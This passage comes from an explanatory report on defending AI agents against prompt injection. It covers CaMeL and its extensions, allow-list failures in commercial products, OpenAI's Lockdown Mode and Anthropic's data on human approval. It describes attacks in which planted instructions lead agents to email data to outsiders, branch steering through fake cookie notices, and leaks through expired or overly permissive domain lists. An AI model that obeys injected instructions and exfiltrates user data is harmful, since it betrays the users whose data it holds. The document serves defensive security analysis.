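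Meta suggests three ways for a mail assistant to follow the rule. The assistant could read only emails from trusted senders, work without any real private data, or send email only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Only the third keeps the assistant very useful, since most people want help with mail from strangers and with their own data. The rule is easy to remember and apply, but it guarantees less than CaMeL. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in the agent's answer, and that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

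### Several agents, and agents that operate a screen

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running on GPT-5.2 and protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants' details on Slack. The first agent fetched the data and the coordinating agent had it summarised, both without reading it. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent sent the summary to Slack and also emailed it to an outsider.

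They also prove that, under a mild assumption, any system in which one agent calls another loses control-flow integrity if some tool returns untrusted data. To fix this, they send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The last two rates are almost the same, so they don't show that CaMeL on each agent no longer guarantees control-flow integrity.

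Screen-operating agents are harder to restrict because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. A separate vision model then found buttons and answered yes-or-no questions about the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo.

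The paper reports that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts worked, which assumes that somebody can pick out a successful one. On a single attempt, the agent completed 31 of the same 109 tasks, or 28%. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planning model again at every step.

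An attacker can still choose which branch of the plan the agent follows. Many plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so an advertisement that imitates one can lead the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model as a check, but attacks got past both. Policies like CaMeL's are also hard to apply here, because a click specifies only a position on the screen, whereas a call to send an email includes a recipient that a program can check.

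### Restrictions in products

Products mostly use simpler restrictions, such as sandboxes and narrow credentials. A sandbox lets an agent run code without reaching the rest of the computer. Narrow credentials limit what a thief could do with them, and Willison advises giving coding agents only keys to test accounts with strict spending limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't show which actions somebody has authorised. The default permissions in AgentCorruption had this problem.

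Willison argues that the easiest part of the trifecta to remove is usually the way out. Many products therefore let an agent contact only certain websites. Outsiders have repeatedly found gaps in these limits, as Willison records in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*:

- In September 2025, Salesforce's agent could load images only from approved domains, but one of them had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data. Salesforce corrected the list and restricted outgoing links.
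- In November 2025, the default list for the browser in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests.
- In January 2026, the list for Anthropic's Cowork included Anthropic's own interface, where an attacker with an account could collect a victim's files.
- In July 2026, Claude's chat assistant could open only addresses that came from the user, from a search, or from a page it had already opened. A researcher's site learned a user's name, home city and employer from the links the assistant chose to follow. Anthropic stopped it from following links found on such pages.

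In the first three cases, the software enforced its list correctly, but the list was wrong. The fourth case shows the gap in explicit secrecy in practice, because the assistant's choices revealed the data.

OpenAI moved further towards containing damage in 2026. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. According to LLMBase's summary, OpenAI concluded that agents, like customer-service staff, will sometimes be deceived, so the system around them should limit the consequences.

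Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began offering to ordinary ChatGPT users in June, restricts the outgoing requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Willison approves of it because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but he infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against someone determined to steal data. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the mode as a tool for people at elevated risk who accept some loss of function. The company states that an injection can still affect the accuracy of an answer in this mode. It also says that a separate safeguard for links should stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address, but that this safeguard doesn't make the page itself trustworthy.

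### A defence fitted to its benchmark

Zhao and colleagues added two layers of defence to OpenClaw and repeated their LivePI attacks. The first layer searches incoming text for typical injection patterns. The second applies fixed rules to each tool call and allows it, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. The attack success rate on GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to zero. On 123 ordinary tasks, the defence held eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

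Zhao and colleagues warn that they tailored the defence to LivePI's attacks and tested it on only one model. Seven of the rules covered the attacks' specific targets, such as the cryptocurrency wallet and the firewall. The low rate of interruptions is partly due to the choice of tasks, since many used tools that those rules didn't cover. The result of zero also depends on the assumption that a reviewer would have rejected the malicious calls that the defence only held for review.

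### Whether people read what they approve

That assumption is doubtful. Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

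Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made them worse at spotting danger, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Adding human review to auto mode would have helped very little, raising the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and paid testers may take less care than people protecting their own files. Still, the difference is so large that a fairer test would probably also find one. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Auto mode also relies on a model's judgement, so it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that CaMeL does.

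Confirmation is more promising when the user can answer the question. A developer has to work out what a long command would do, whereas a mailbox owner can tell at a glance that a summary for Ana shouldn't go to a plant seller. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider reviewing a draft email on a desktop computer a fairly light burden, since the user is expecting the draft anyway. Reviewing one through a voice assistant is much harder, and even a careful reader can miss data hidden in the text. Anthropic's experiment didn't include these easier questions, so it doesn't show how much better people would do on them.

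### What a sound design leaves open

CaMeL would not block the seller's false claim that the plant contract expires at midnight. The reading model would include the claim in the summary, and Ana would receive it as planned. An email could also cause the reading model to return an empty summary, as Costa and colleagues note. A stricter policy could block the sending of any text derived from untrusted mail, but then the assistant couldn't summarise mail.

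Recommendations raise a similar problem. If a separate model call reads each product review, a malicious review can raise the rating of its own product but can't lower a rival's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that the attacker could have achieved as much by writing a positive review. Separating the reviews is an improvement, but it won't help a shopper who relies on reviews that the seller wrote.

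An agent can also do harm using only the actions in its plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that is allowed only to find and move files. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

Someone also has to write the policies. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets the agent send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data. This would block payment of a forged invoice, but also of every genuine invoice that arrives by email, because the amount is in the email. A company that relaxed the rule for amounts would have to decide how large a forged amount it could tolerate.

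CaMeL also applies its policies to one tool call at a time. The policies can't easily express a requirement such as "close every incident ticket you open", and they may detect a forbidden step only after the agent has done most of the work. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs and has the planning model repair it if it breaks a rule. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans. It can also use a language model to derive formal requirements from the user's request, and a mistake in that translation would leave the agent following the wrong rule.

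Tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text are the hardest for these defences to handle. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever a shared to-do list says, nobody can write the plan before reading the list. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, 43% of its team-chat tasks and 5% of its office tasks as data-dependent in this way.

Their partial solution is to let only a small amount of information through. To find out whether an email asks for a meeting, the planning model needs a single yes or no. An answer chosen from m options carries at most

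log₂ m

bits, so a choice among eight permitted actions carries three. Three bits are far too few to contain a new instruction. But they are enough to select the most harmful of the eight actions, so the designer still has to make sure that all eight are tolerable.

### Who has tested the guarantees

A proof of control-flow integrity holds however clever the attacker is, so it avoids the main weakness of the tests on detectors and trained models. But it applies only if the interpreter has no bugs, the labels are right, and the real system matches the one in the proof. Outsiders are best placed to check those conditions.

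CaMeL's own developers contributed to much of the follow-up work on it. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both the multi-agent paper and the paper on screen-operating agents, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote the second. Both papers report serious weaknesses, which makes them more credible, but their tests left out the data policies and so covered only half of the design. Nikolaou and colleagues worked independently of CaMeL's developers, but they aimed to extend the system rather than break it. The attack results for FIDES on AgentDojo and for LivePI's defence come from the developers of those defences.

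Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack auto mode. None of the company's 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and Willison has asked for more independent confirmation.

The restrictions on websites and links have been through much tougher tests. Outsiders attacked them in finished products, in scenarios the vendors did not choose, and found gaps the vendors had missed. CaMeL and FIDES offer far stronger guarantees in theory, but they have not yet been tested in a comparable way.
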